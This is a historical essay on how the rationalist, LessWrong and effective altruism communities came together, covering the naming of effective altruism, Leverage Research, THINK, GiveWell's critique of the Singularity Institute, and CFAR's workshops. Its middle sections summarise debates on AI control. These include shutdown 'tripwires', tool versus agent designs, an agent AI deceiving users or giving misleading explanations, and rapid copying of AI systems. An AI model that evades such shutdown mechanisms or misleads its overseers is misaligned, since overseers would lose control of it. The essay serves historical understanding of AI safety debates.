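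Wiblin had been active on Felicifia, a utilitarian forum, and in 2012 he became an author of Overcoming Bias. The blog's *About* page explains that Hanson wanted more time to write a book, so Wiblin, Grace and Shulman joined him. The new authors included people from Felicifia and the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had left the blog three years before.

Katja Grace was a visiting fellow at both the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Katja Grace*. She later worked at MIRI, where she ran AI Impacts, a project on when and how AI will affect society. She also wrote about charity, and her essay "Estimation Is the Best We Have" appears in the *EA Handbook*, in the same part as chapters by GiveWell's two founders.

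Ryan Carey, who published the handbook on his website, connected the groups by giving them places to read each other's work. He helped open the second Felicifia in 2008 and launched the Effective Altruism Forum in 2014. The handbook opens with pieces by three writers from different circles. Singer's drowning child comes first, followed by MacAskill on what effective altruism is and Yudkowsky on scope neglect, people's failure to care more when there are more victims.

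### Which way did they move?

The clearest job changes were moves away from the Singularity Institute. Shulman went to 80,000 Hours and the Future of Humanity Institute, and Muehlhauser went to GiveWell. Sinick does not really fit this pattern, because he was following GiveWell before he started reading LessWrong. Beckstead moved between Oxford and GiveWell in both directions.

Ideas travelled both ways between the rationalists and the effective altruists. Shulman and Christiano brought arguments about extinction and AI to GiveWell. Beckstead took GiveWell's self-reviews to Oxford, and Sinick explained to LessWrong's readers why he no longer trusted estimates based on one line of evidence.

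Few of the eight seem to have held posts in two groups at once. Beckstead did from 2014, when he worked for Open Philanthropy and was a trustee in Oxford, and Shulman probably did in early 2012. Ord co-founded Giving What We Can, which worked on poverty, and was also a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, which worked on extinction risk. Both organisations were in Oxford. More often, people were friends or corresponded with members of a group that did not employ them.

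The ordinary member was less connected than these careers suggest. People who became prominent left staff pages, interviews and memoirs, but someone who read LessWrong for a year or gave quietly to VillageReach usually left no record. The organisations were also tiny. GiveWell had about eight staff in the summer of 2012, so one recruit from LessWrong made up about an eighth of its staff but a negligible share of LessWrong's readers.

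Kaufman's early years may be more typical of donors. He read Singer's essay at the end of 2008 and sent his first donation to Oxfam the following April. That June, Julia Wise, who made these decisions with him, found GiveWell's website, and by early 2012 they were giving to its top charity. He remembers GiveWell as the centre of the "smart-giving movement" in 2011, and he mentions neither LessWrong nor AI in his account of those years.

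## How did they come to share a name and organisations?

In March 2012 Jeff Kaufman was unsure what to call a movement in which he included GiveWell, Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours. In *A Name for a Movement?* (2012) he listed eight names then in use, including smart giving, optimal philanthropy, efficient charity and effective altruism, and said he was leaning towards "Smart Giving" or "Effective Giving". He did not mention LessWrong or the Singularity Institute. Within a year he added a note that the community seemed to have standardised on "Effective Altruism". That name probably caught on because of a vote that a group in Oxford had held three months before he wrote.

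### The vote of December 2011

Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours planned to register as one charity so that they could hire paid staff, and the charity needed a name. They also wanted a word for the people they hoped to recruit. MacAskill (2014) recalls in *The history of the term 'effective altruism'* that most existing terms were about charity, and that the only common one for people who tried to do good effectively with their whole lives was the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder". In October 2011 he complained in an email to colleagues that the lack of a better word had been a real obstacle.

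The directors asked for name suggestions. One organiser split the ideas into three lists of words and asked everyone to send back the combinations they liked. The lists had nine words for an ethical position, such as "altruist", "utilitarian" and "benetarian"; nine for pursuing it as fully as possible, such as "hardcore", "rational" and "effective"; and seven for a group of people. This led to a shortlist of fifteen names, from Effective Utilitarian Community to Big Visions Network. Four contained "rational" and only two contained "effective".

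The vote took place on 5 December. MacAskill names 17 voters, including himself, Ord, Beckstead and Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, though he is not certain the list is complete. It includes neither of GiveWell's founders. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser are also absent, as is Shulman, who had started writing for 80,000 Hours the month before. So one of the three groups that came to use the name chose it almost entirely by itself.

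"Centre for Effective Altruism" won by a clear margin. MacAskill had pushed for "Effective Altruism", while Michelle Hutchinson, who was about to become one of the first paid staff, preferred "Rational Altruism". People from Leverage Research, a new American group, preferred "Strategic Altruism", but no name on the shortlist contains "strategic". According to MacAskill, nobody felt very strongly about the choice.

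The founders intended the Centre to have no public presence and "just be a legal entity". MacAskill thought effective altruism was too abstract an idea to catch on. Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage, and Mark Lee, one of the voters, disagreed, and MacAskill later admitted they had been right. The Centre soon became much more than a legal entity, and from 2015 it ran the movement's main conference.

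### Earlier uses of the phrase

The earliest known use of the phrase "effective altruism" predates the Oxford group's. In January 2003 someone called Anand wrote a page titled "EffectiveAltruism" for the wiki of SL4, Yudkowsky's mailing list about superintelligent AI. Anand argued that giving $1,000 to an AIDS foundation would be a good deed, but that if the donor knew of a way to do much greater and longer-lasting good, choosing that instead would be more altruistic, even if it was less satisfying emotionally. The best examples Anand knew of were kinds of work on the singularity, so Anand was already ranking AI above other causes.

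Yudkowsky used "effective altruist" in *Scope Insensitivity*, an essay that *[SEQ RERUN] Scope Insensitivity* dates to 14 May 2007. He described an experiment in which researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. People seem to picture a single bird covered in oil and decide what to pay based on that image, so Yudkowsky told would-be effective altruists to reason from the numbers.

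In December 2014 a reader told MacAskill that his history was unfair to MIRI. The reader argued that because Ord and others at the Centre had read LessWrong, it was a stretch even to say that they had reinvented the term independently. Yudkowsky replied the following May that he was proud to have used the phrase once, but that saying he had coined it "might be giving me too much credit". He added that there are only so many things to call the idea, and that it would be more surprising if Ord remembered the sentence than if he didn't.

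The Oxford group's method supports Yudkowsky's account. Combining nine words for an ethical position with nine words for maximising gives 81 pairs, including "effective altruist". Somebody may still have suggested "effective" because they half remembered an essay, but the group could have arrived at the phrase without it.

### 80,000 Hours

MacAskill and Todd started 80,000 Hours in 2011 to help people choose careers that do a lot of good. MacAskill dates its soft launch to February, while the EA Forum's *80,000 Hours* says they founded it in July. The organisation was first called High Impact Careers. Its later name refers to the number of hours in a career of forty hours a week, fifty weeks a year, for forty years. The founders thought people should spend some of that time deciding how to use the rest.

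Todd had studied physics and philosophy at Oxford. In its notes on his history of the organisation, 80,000 Hours mentions Brian Tomasik's blog and a talk by Ord that convinced Todd to take the Giving What We Can pledge. Like Tomasik, 80,000 Hours strongly emphasised earning to give in its early years. From around 2015 it turned towards work in research, advocacy and policy.

Also in 2015, 80,000 Hours became one of the first nonprofits to go through Y Combinator, a start-up programme in California. It has since advised more than 5,000 people one to one, according to Cliffipedia's *Benjamin Todd*. Unlike Leverage and its student network, 80,000 Hours still pursues its original purpose.

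### Leverage Research

Geoff Anders founded Leverage Research at the beginning of 2011 with six members. When he introduced it to LessWrong's readers about a year later, it had more than twenty members, over half of them from the circle around LessWrong and the Singularity Institute. They included Jasen Murray, who had led the institute's Rationality Boot Camp, and Justin Shovelain, who had been a visiting fellow there for two years.

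The group aimed to make the world much better by the most effective means, and its members were willing to consider almost anything. They had studied how to persuade people to take the risks of artificial general intelligence seriously, and had begun to analyse how an AI catastrophe might happen. They were also looking for ways to make people more intelligent. Anders had his own theory of psychology, Connection Theory, which explains people's actions and beliefs by a few basic goals that they protect from contrary evidence.

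Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, welcomed another group working on existential risk but doubted its methods. He objected that the work on Connection Theory cited almost no cognitive science and seemed to rest on folk psychology, philosophy and personal anecdote. Anders replied that he believed the theory was false but cared whether it was useful. He credited it with letting him work more than 13 hours a day for over two years, and expected that other people could do the same. Another reader pointed out that self-help techniques often work for the person who invents them but much less well for everyone else.

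Leverage brought the communities together mainly by running events and lending volunteers. According to *Updates from Leverage Research* (Hesketh-Rowe 2021), it hosted a large LessWrong meetup in Brooklyn in February 2012, provided volunteer instructors for the Center for Applied Rationality, and ran the Effective Altruism Summits of 2013 and 2014. Larissa Hesketh-Rowe joined Leverage in 2019, after running the Centre for Effective Altruism, so she did not witness these events herself.

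By its own account, the group stopped researching artificial general intelligence before mid-2014 because it seemed too risky. Leverage Research (2023) also reports that it turned down a $10 million venture fund that year to concentrate on psychological training. Its leaders hoped that people who understood their own minds better would get better at studying minds, which would in turn deepen their understanding of themselves. They kept part of the research secret. The project grew to 45 people at its peak and cost $3.8 million over eight and a half years, not counting its for-profit companies. Anders dissolved it in June 2019, after its teams had stopped working well together and some researchers appeared to be harmed by the work. A much smaller Leverage then took up the history of science.

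Outsiders had little to judge Leverage by in the meantime. A critic's post, *Leverage Research: reviewing the basic facts*, counted more than 100 person-years of work by about 2018 but only seven posts on the organisation's blog. The critic credited Leverage with the two Summits and early work on comparing causes.

### THINK

In June 2012, Anthis's *Strategic/Effective Altruism Network* (WeAreNow 2012) announced a plan for student groups across the United States and abroad. The network's name combined "strategic", the word Leverage preferred, with "effective altruism", which had won the Oxford vote. By August the network had changed its name to The High Impact Network, or THINK. Its organisers wrote ready-made sessions on charities, careers and self-improvement, so that any bright student could lead a group without already knowing the ideas. They looked for leaders by writing to people such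 as student presidents and newspaper editors.

Felicifia's members were pleased, but Arepo passed on a criticism he had heard that LessWrong's readers outnumbered all the other effective altruists, so they might dominate any network and scare off newcomers who did not think existential risk was the best thing to work on. Another member, Ruairi, shared the worry and asked whether the network would consider animal charities. Anthis replied that the network's members had very diverse interests and that domination by LessWrong had not been a problem.

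He also said that THINK would not be "directly involved with Leverage", but Hesketh-Rowe lists it among the projects that Leverage ran. Ruairi thought that THINK's leader, Mark Lee, worked for Leverage. THINK's listing on the volunteering site Idealist, *The High Impact Network*, gives its location as Brooklyn and says it is for people "interested in strategic altruism". These details suggest a close connection with Leverage. Both accounts could be partly right, since Leverage let its members choose their own projects and many of THINK's volunteers came from elsewhere.

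Raymond Arnold presented the network on LessWrong that August in *The High Impact Network (THINK)*. He wrote that its members were united by a process and a commitment to rigour rather than by a cause or an ethical theory. About 30 volunteers and six directors together put in 170 hours a week, or about five hours each. Twenty groups were preparing to start in the autumn, and another thirty were under discussion.

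One reader was unimpressed, because joining a Facebook group takes little commitment and the website showed no sign of twenty well-organised groups. An organiser admitted that the fifty possible groups ranged from almost certain to "might possibly happen". Another reader suggested that THINK would attract more people if it removed existential risk from its web page. The reply was that the organisers watched their "weird-budget", meaning how many strange ideas newcomers would tolerate, but that dropping the topic would defeat much of the purpose. Students who came to hear about effective charities could therefore expect to hear about existential risk too.

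That October, 80,000 Hours' *Introducing THINK* (2012) recommended the new groups to its readers and said that not long before there had been "zero organizations focused on effective altruism". But THINK reached only about a dozen American campuses and faded within a year or two, and another network took over the remaining chapters.

### GiveWell and Good Ventures

In June 2012, GiveWell announced a close partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation that gives away the wealth of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Timelines Wiki, Good Ventures has been one of GiveWell's main funders ever since, and a major donor to the charities GiveWell recommends. The partnership mattered because it gave GiveWell a reason to compare causes, which GiveWell had refused to do in 2009, though it did not bring in staff from Oxford or LessWrong.

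GiveWell's staff had started out writing for individual donors, but they were now advising a large foundation, Good Ventures. The two organisations looked for causes together under the name GiveWell Labs, which later became Open Philanthropy. GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) reports that the most common advice the staff received was to choose what they were passionate about. Many people feared that a commitment based on analysis would not be genuine or last. GiveWell answered that wanting to do the most good is itself a passion.

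### Singer's talk and the shared label

The new name spread gradually during 2012. 80,000 Hours put up a page about effective altruism in March, and the Facebook group followed in November. Peter Singer gave a TED talk on effective altruism in March 2013, which went online that May. MacAskill thinks the talk "really solidified the term". But Kaufman noted on 28 February that the community had settled on the name, so existing members had apparently decided before Singer spoke. The talk probably did more to spread the name outside the community.

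In August 2013 GiveWell announced that it was proud to belong to the "nascent 'effective altruist' movement" and referred readers to Singer's talk. Karnofsky, who wrote the post, defined effective altruism as an attempt to get the most good out of "each dollar and each hour", which covered time as well as money. The rival names had mostly been about giving, as Kaufman (2015) notes in *Giving vs doing*, and by then the movement's focus was shifting from giving to doing. "Effective altruist" could easily describe a researcher who worked on AI for a modest salary, who would have been an odd member of a "smart giving" movement.

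The definition also leaves the cause open. Karnofsky wrote that effective altruists should be willing to work on any cause, because work on some problems does far more good than work on others. Effective altruists call this cause neutrality, which means choosing causes by how much good they can do rather than by prior attachment. For example, a woman whose father died of cancer might give to malaria prevention because her money would save more lives there. People who donated money for bed nets, handed out leaflets about farm animals or studied AI could all consider themselves part of one movement, even if each thought the others had chosen badly.

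In the comments on GiveWell's post, a reader called Brad worried that effective altruists would neglect malnutrition, climate change and other large problems because nobody could yet verify which charities helped with them. Kaufman replied that if Brad was right about where the most good could be done, he should tell effective altruists that they could be more effective, not that effective altruism was wrong. Someone who thought AI was more important than malaria could make the same argument to GiveWell's donors. Karnofsky agreed with Kaufman, and said GiveWell had so far concentrated on measurable, short-term results and was trying to change that.

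The members still disagreed about which questions were worth their time. Karnofsky gave the example of whether enabling a birth is as valuable as preventing a death. Some effective altruists thought such questions were important to work on, while GiveWell doubted that more research would make progress on them. The answer matters because people who count future births this way will value preventing extinction far more than people who count only those already alive.

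## Why did GiveWell decline to recommend the Singularity Institute, and what changed later?

In May 2012, Holden Karnofsky advised LessWrong's readers not to give money to the Singularity Institute. He thought that its work on AI would probably have no effect, and that any effect it did have would make human extinction more likely. Fifteen months later he announced that GiveWell belonged to the effective altruist movement, and by 2016 he was calling AI risk an outstanding opportunity for philanthropy.

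Karnofsky had been following the institute for two years before he wrote the review. In June 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI held enormous risks and benefits, and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He admired people at the institute for asking how to do as much good as possible, but did not think donating to it was a strong way to do that. When he interviewed the staff the next February and asked what they were doing, they first listed a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as nutrition (Karnofsky, 2011).

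Later in 2011 Karnofsky debated AI with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped build Skype and supported the institute. They disagreed about whether useful safety work was possible yet (Tallinn and Karnofsky 2011). Tallinn wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it departed from expected behaviour. Karnofsky compared such work to designing Facebook before the internet existed.

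GiveWell's readers kept asking for an evaluation of the institute. At first the staff could reply that they covered only certain fields, such as international aid, but GiveWell Labs was open to giving opportunities of any kind. Karnofsky therefore explained his refusal in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he posted only on LessWrong because he expected everyone interested to see it there. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's director, read a draft, as did Dario Amodei, Nick Beckstead, Jonah Sinick and Cari Tuna, who ran Good Ventures. GiveWell as a whole supported the decision, but Karnofsky took sole responsibility for the arguments.

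### Would a theory of "Friendly AI" make AI safer?

As Karnofsky understood it, the institute argued that within 20 to 100 years somebody might build an AI vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way. The AI would probably have a utility function, which is a rule that scores possible states of the world, and would act to get the highest score. Nobody could stop it. The things people value are a tiny part of what is possible, so a carelessly written rule would leave most of them out. For example, a system scored on the share of a hospital's patients who recover might turn away everyone who was seriously ill. The institute called an AI "Friendly" if its utility function was reasonably consistent with what humans want, and hoped to work out how to write such a function before anyone needed it.

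Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that the institute had built its AI, that it had what it believed was an airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the argument. He thought that switching the AI on would still have a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe. The programmers might have made mistakes translating their values into mathematics, or chosen values with terrible consequences they had not foreseen. The AI might also have a mistaken picture of the world that nobody would notice until the AI had changed its surroundings.

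Karnofsky quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice. Karnofsky's underlying worry was that complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them.

Yudkowsky agreed that the problem was hard but asked how Karnofsky could know in advance that all those people would miss something. He argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so. He also said he did not expect a proof to guarantee safety. He thought an AI that rewrites itself might work if its designers had proved that its goals would stay the same, but would certainly fail without that proof. Muehlhauser added that a small chance of success was better than none, since somebody would build the machine anyway.

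If Karnofsky's 90% estimate was right, it was a strong reason not to switch such a machine on but a much weaker reason not to study the problem, unless studying it encouraged people to build the machine. Karnofsky thought it did, because he believed the institute was steering people away from a safer design.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky's example of a safer design was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes for distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Because the program is not designed to bring about any outcome, deceiving the driver would serve no purpose.

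Karnofsky called software like this a tool. Both a tool and an agent calculate which action would do best by some measure, given the data they have. A tool then shows the user the result, with the likely consequences and the alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. He believed that nearly all existing software either was a tool or could easily become one. IBM's quiz-playing program Watson answered aloud on television, but it could have listed its top answers with a score for each instead. A very intelligent tool might help people work out how to build a safe agent, which would make the institute's earlier theories unnecessary.

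Supporters of the Singularity Institute had already given Karnofsky several reasons why building AI as a tool rather than an agent would not work. Some thought that a powerful AI would have to improve its own code and would become an agent by doing so. He replied that programmers could run the improvement for a set number of rounds and stop with a better tool. Others said that an AI would need to act in order to gather data, and he answered that it could recommend what data to collect. A third group expected people to build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. Karnofsky doubted that anyone so reckless would slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, and thought the remedy was security against such people.

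Yudkowsky replied on 12 June, arguing that a tool good enough to matter could not list and score every possible plan, because there are far too many. Computer scientists needed decades of research to write a program that could solve any position of a Rubik's Cube in at most twenty moves. A machine that found better plans than people can would have to do that kind of original research itself, and would no longer much resemble a route planner.

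Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the machine's advice. Suppose it gives them a DNA sequence for a protein that is supposed to cure cancer. They cannot work out how the protein will fold, so they must trust the machine or do without the cure. Its designers might program it to prefer plans that people understand, but then they have to define understanding mathematically, and a bad definition could reward a misleading explanation. He concluded that building a safe tool required much the same specialists as building a safe agent, and that the institute existed to employ them.

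In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Yudkowsky rejected a reader's suggestion that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. He accepted that tools might be somewhat safer, but argued that calling a program a tool does not make it much easier to get the mathematics right.

The two men later argued about whether people could understand a powerful program's reasoning. Karnofsky pointed out that Google Maps does not work the way his mind does, yet he can get the information he needs from its display. Yudkowsky cited the program that won a million-dollar prize from Netflix for predicting which films customers would like. It blended 107 algorithms, and he thought anyone would struggle to say why it made a given prediction. Karnofsky guessed that its makers had good ways of finding out, though neither man had asked them.

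Yudkowsky was more persuasive in answering Karnofsky's charge that the institute had been negligent in publishing almost nothing on tool AI. He could name a long list of AI researchers and science fiction writers who had proposed other solutions or none. He also noted that plenty of software acts without human approval, from trading programs to the stability control in cars.

### Was the scenario too specific?

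Karnofsky also objected that the institute's scenario needed too many things to happen together. It seemed to require a sudden jump to an AI that was better than people at everything. He thought it more likely that specialised programs would keep overtaking people in one field after another, and would change the world so much that any theory written in 2012 would be useless. He also thought programmers might make AI Friendly without a separate theory. Apple's programmers judged Siri by whether it helped people, so making it more intelligent already meant making it more helpful. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

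He had other doubts, including whether advanced AI was close and whether a hostile AI would bother to attack people. Humans are far cleverer than mosquitoes and would like to be rid of them, but have not eradicated them. He said he would have found the institute's case strong if these had been his only objections.

In July, Muehlhauser answered in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* that the case did not depend on a sudden jump. He expected machines eventually to do most tasks because people can easily copy and modify them. He argued that those machines would not necessarily do what people like, that research could improve the odds that they would, and that hardly anyone was doing that research. He added that the change could be fast even if no AI improved itself. If computers became powerful enough before anyone wrote the right program, people could go from one such AI to ten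 billion as quickly as they could copy the software.

This argument was broader and more plausible than the one Karnofsky had summarised. It also gave donors less reason to choose the Singularity Institute in particular, since a university could do similar research. Muehlhauser named Bostrom's institute in Oxford as the other main group in the field, and argued that his own was freer to do unusual things and hire unusual people.

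### The institute's record

Karnofsky judged vaccination charities by whether they repeated something that had worked before. He could not do this with the institute, so he had to judge its staff, and he warned that this might seem personal. His complaints included a lack of impressive endorsements and a shortage of goals for measuring progress. He also thought the staff spent too much time on LessWrong posts and popular books, and too little on AI.

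Karnofsky was particularly bothered that people around the institute seemed to believe they were more rational than others. The institute was then setting up a separate group to teach rationality. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but did not think they showed that their author was rational, any more than good essays about basketball show that the writer can play. As evidence, he wanted to see successful businesses, major prizes or clear innovations. He feared that people who are too sure of their own reasoning will blame their critics' thinking when they fail to convince them.

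The institute had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, more than a fifth of that year's budget of $541,080. Muehlhauser later explained that two former employees had taken the money, and that the institute had won judgments against both and recovered several thousand dollars.

Some supporters told Karnofsky that the institute deserved money even if its chance of success was tiny, because so much was at stake. He considered this a form of "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises a reward so large that you should hand it over if you go by expected value. Yudkowsky also rejected the tiny-chance argument, and Muehlhauser said that the institute thought the probability of a large effect was not tiny. Karnofsky still suspected that the issue explained much of the disagreement between GiveWell's supporters and the institute's, and he later wrote an essay on the two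 styles of reasoning.

He advised donors who cared about extinction to put their money in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they could recommend grants later, and wait for better organisations. He called reducing such risks a relatively promising cause and planned to investigate it. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

### What the institute conceded and changed

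Muehlhauser had told Karnofsky before publication that he generally agreed. He thought the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken in ways the institute had never clearly explained. Karnofsky counted this response in the institute's favour.

On the day the review appeared, Muehlhauser posted a long list of improvements made since he joined the staff in September 2011. The institute now had a strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a working donor database and a list of its research problems, and three or four people regularly checked the bank accounts. He expected it to publish more peer-reviewed work in 2012 than in all previous years combined. Most of these changes were under way before the review, so it did not cause them.

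Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed. He wrote that many of the changes had cost almost nothing and that the list of research problems had taken him 16 hours. Much of the rest came from a beginner's handbook for nonprofits. When he became director and phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the institute had lacked "general rationality" rather than money. Karnofsky had accused the staff of overrating their own general rationality.

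Yudkowsky said he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded either. Donations had kept it going long enough to find Muehlhauser.

In July Muehlhauser conceded that people at the institute, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality. But he rejected wealth and prizes as the test of it because, he said, success depends more on things such as intelligence, inheritance and hard work. He defended the time spent on LessWrong and popular writing by arguing that research on Friendly AI would need several million dollars a year and exceptional mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a community before it could get either.

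### How LessWrong's readers took it

Readers liked the review and eventually voted it up to 323 points, against 152 for Yudkowsky's reply and 71 for Muehlhauser's. One member thought it so good that he opened a separate thread for each of its objections. In the thread on the organisation, *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique*, a reader called the criticism "Harsh but true".

Another reader there doubted that the review had persuaded anyone, since most of its points had long circulated on the site. Someone replied that it had persuaded them a good deal, and that they had often heard on LessWrong that donating to the institute was a good idea. Elsewhere, a commenter complained that members had ignored earlier critics who lacked Karnofsky's standing. The warm reception is therefore good evidence that readers could accept criticism from the head of GiveWell, but weaker evidence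 that they welcomed it from anyone.

It is hard to tell how the argument affected donations. In *I was wondering—what fraction of people here agree with Holden's advice*, one reader saw a good chance that Karnofsky was right, but had already been giving to a malaria charity that GiveWell recommended. Two others donated $3,000 and $1,100 in response to Muehlhauser's July post. One enthusiast wrote that the institute desperately needed to hire someone like Karnofsky. Three years later, GiveWell hired Muehlhauser.

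### From GiveWell Labs to Open Philanthropy

Karnofsky kept talking to the institute after it became MIRI. In Open Philanthropy's *10-27-2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he pressed Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser on who was doing what. Yudkowsky planned to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as he could, perhaps posting a first draft on Facebook. Muehlhauser talked about workshops and small trials of outreach and research. By then they were giving him the kind of detail he had found lacking in 2012.

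By this time GiveWell Labs was looking into global catastrophic risks, threats that could do enormous damage around the world whether or not they ended humanity, such as a pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population. In *01-16-2014 conversation on existential risk* (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky, 2014), Yudkowsky says he knows Karnofsky's opinions on existential risk mainly from an Effective Altruism Summit. Karnofsky told him that global catastrophic risks were the right thing to be interested in, and questioned the sharp line others drew between extinction and lesser catastrophes. A donor who took Karnofsky's view could care about AI without first accepting that future generations outweigh everyone alive.

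GiveWell Labs took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014. Its staff wrote a "shallow" overview of AI risk, a short investigation to help them decide what to study further. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* calls it plausible that within the century people will develop systems able to do many or even all of the mental tasks that humans do. In 2015 Open Philanthropy contributed about $1.2 million to a round of AI safety research grants run by the Future of Life Institute and funded mostly by Elon Musk.

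In May 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority that year. He judged it extremely important, highly neglected and reasonably tractable, and called it a larger bet than the organisation was placing on its other areas, though not necessarily in money. In a companion essay, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A collection of specialised programs could meet that definition, so he could take the risk seriously while still doubting, as he had in 2012, that there would be a sudden jump to a machine better than people at everything.

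### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

That September, Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had at first guessed that AI experts had strong reasons for being unconcerned and simply did not bother to argue with people who were worried. The difference between tools and agents seemed to him likely to be one such reason. He gave up this guess as he got to know researchers in AI and machine learning.

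The argument about tools had mattered to Karnofsky partly because it seemed to explain why experts were silent. It lost much of its force once he no longer believed that they had a good answer they were keeping to themselves, which is different from deciding that Yudkowsky had refuted him.

The academic standing of AI risk also mattered. Karnofsky mentioned the reception of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and reports from a January 2015 conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. In 2012 he had asked why such important claims had so few impressive endorsements, and respected researchers were now taking them seriously.

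His opinion of effective altruists had also changed. He had thought them too ready to accept extraordinary claims without extraordinary evidence, and had seen AI risk as a "strange preoccupation" of theirs. By 2016, as he wrote for Open Philanthropy, he considered AI risk a major example of their noticing an important problem early. He trusted them more partly because he thought they had been right about AI, so it is hard to separate his trust in them from his view of AI. Several of them, including Beckstead and Shulman, had also been discussing such questions with him for years.

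He also changed his standards for judging ideas. In the longer version of the essay, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he reconsidered how much weight to give measurable results and feedback, whose absence had been one of his main complaints about the Singularity Institute.

### The arguments of 2012 in the age of language models

For a while, language models seemed to support Karnofsky's view. A chatbot in early 2023 took a question and returned some text, and the user decided what to do with it. These systems answered questions on almost any subject with little sign of pursuing goals, although Yudkowsky had written before the review that even an AI that only answered questions would need goals to decide how to think.

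Developers then enabled the models to run programs, use websites and finish long tasks with little supervision. In the comments on the 2012 review, a system administrator had described doing the same with his own programs. Once a program answered a question reliably, he gave it the power to act so that it would stop interrupting him. Muehlhauser had likewise warned that agents would be so useful that someone would build them. Karnofsky had expected anyone who built a powerful agent to ignore safety research, which now looks wrong because the companies that build agents employ safety researchers.

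The institute's picture of AI has also proved only partly accurate. Nobody writes a utility function into a language model. Companies train models on enormous amounts of text, then on examples and ratings of good behaviour. This is much as Karnofsky imagined when he wrote that helpfulness might become part of what programmers meant by intelligence. But training does not produce the readable calculation that he expected of a tool. Researchers can only partly explain why a model gives a particular answer, which is closer to what Yudkowsky feared.

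Companies have also released a series of models, correcting faults as they find them, rather than relying on one untested machine. This gives them the feedback that Karnofsky thought any complex plan needed. Yudkowsky wrote in 2012 that he would be fairly relaxed if humanity had two hundred years to solve the problem and faced no penalty for wrong guesses. He was worried about a mistake that nobody would survive to correct, and experience with weaker models cannot rule out such a mistake.

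## What did the Center for Applied Rationality's workshops contribute?

When Karnofsky reviewed the Singularity Institute in May 2012, it was setting up a separate group to teach rationality, which became the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). For the next few years, CFAR's workshops brought rationalists, effective altruists and AI researchers together at retreat centres for days at a time. Many attendees said the workshops had improved their lives, but there is much less evidence that the workshops changed which problems they worked on.

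### From minicamps to a separate organisation

Anna Salamon had worked at the institute since 2008. According to Rice and Naik's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, she volunteered in 2011 to work on Yudkowsky's old problem of getting people to think clearly about AI risk. The institute held a week-long "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk" that May. Salamon advertised three more minicamps for 2012 under the shorter title "Rationality and Awesomeness".

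EA Forum's *Center for Applied Rationality* lists Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch as the center's four founders. Galef, a blogger and podcaster, was president until 2016, and Salamon was executive director. Smith had a doctorate in mathematics education, and Critch had done mathematics research.

The institute had practical reasons for letting the project go. Its director, Muehlhauser, admitted in *SI's Summer 2012 Matching Drive Ends July 31st* (2012) that donors were anxious to see it move from building a community to doing research on Friendly AI, and handing over the rationality work was a large part of that move. Muehlhauser (2012) told newsletter subscribers that CFAR would turn decades of cognitive science into usable techniques, test them in randomised trials, and build a community of tens of thousands, though five years later CFAR had 909 alumni.

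Some supporters expected the institute to benefit anyway. One donor gave $6,000 to CFAR that summer because he thought CFAR would help the institute by finding talented people for a Friendly AI team and attracting more donors and volunteers. Muehlhauser wrote that CFAR's summer camp for gifted mathematics students would have no classes on existential risk, but that some students might become interested "by osmosis".

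The Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012) called CFAR "now-separate" and announced a major transition for the Institute, which had spent twelve years largely on movement-building. The separation was only partial, since in spring 2013 Muehlhauser still worked in the office where CFAR's instructors developed and tested their lessons.

### Four days at a retreat

Julia Galef's *New applied rationality workshops (April, May, and July)* (2013) describes three four-day workshops near San Francisco. Each cost $3,900 per person, including food and lodging. Participants had six hours of classes on each of the first three days and spent the fourth planning how to use the material at home. Classes had four to six people, and the instructors changed the groups so that everyone met. Staff then held one-to-one follow-up sessions for six weeks. Participants could get a refund if they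 thought the workshop had not been worth the money.

The price limited who could come, although Galef encouraged people to apply for financial aid even if they doubted they would qualify. Open Philanthropy gave CFAR a two-year grant in 2016, and CFAR planned to spend $100,000 of the first year's money on workshop scholarships, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality general support* (2016). That would have paid for about 25 places at the 2013 price. The early workshops seem to have had around 25 participants and later ones around 32. CFAR ran twenty main workshops between 2013 and 2015, so they probably reached between 500 and 650 people.

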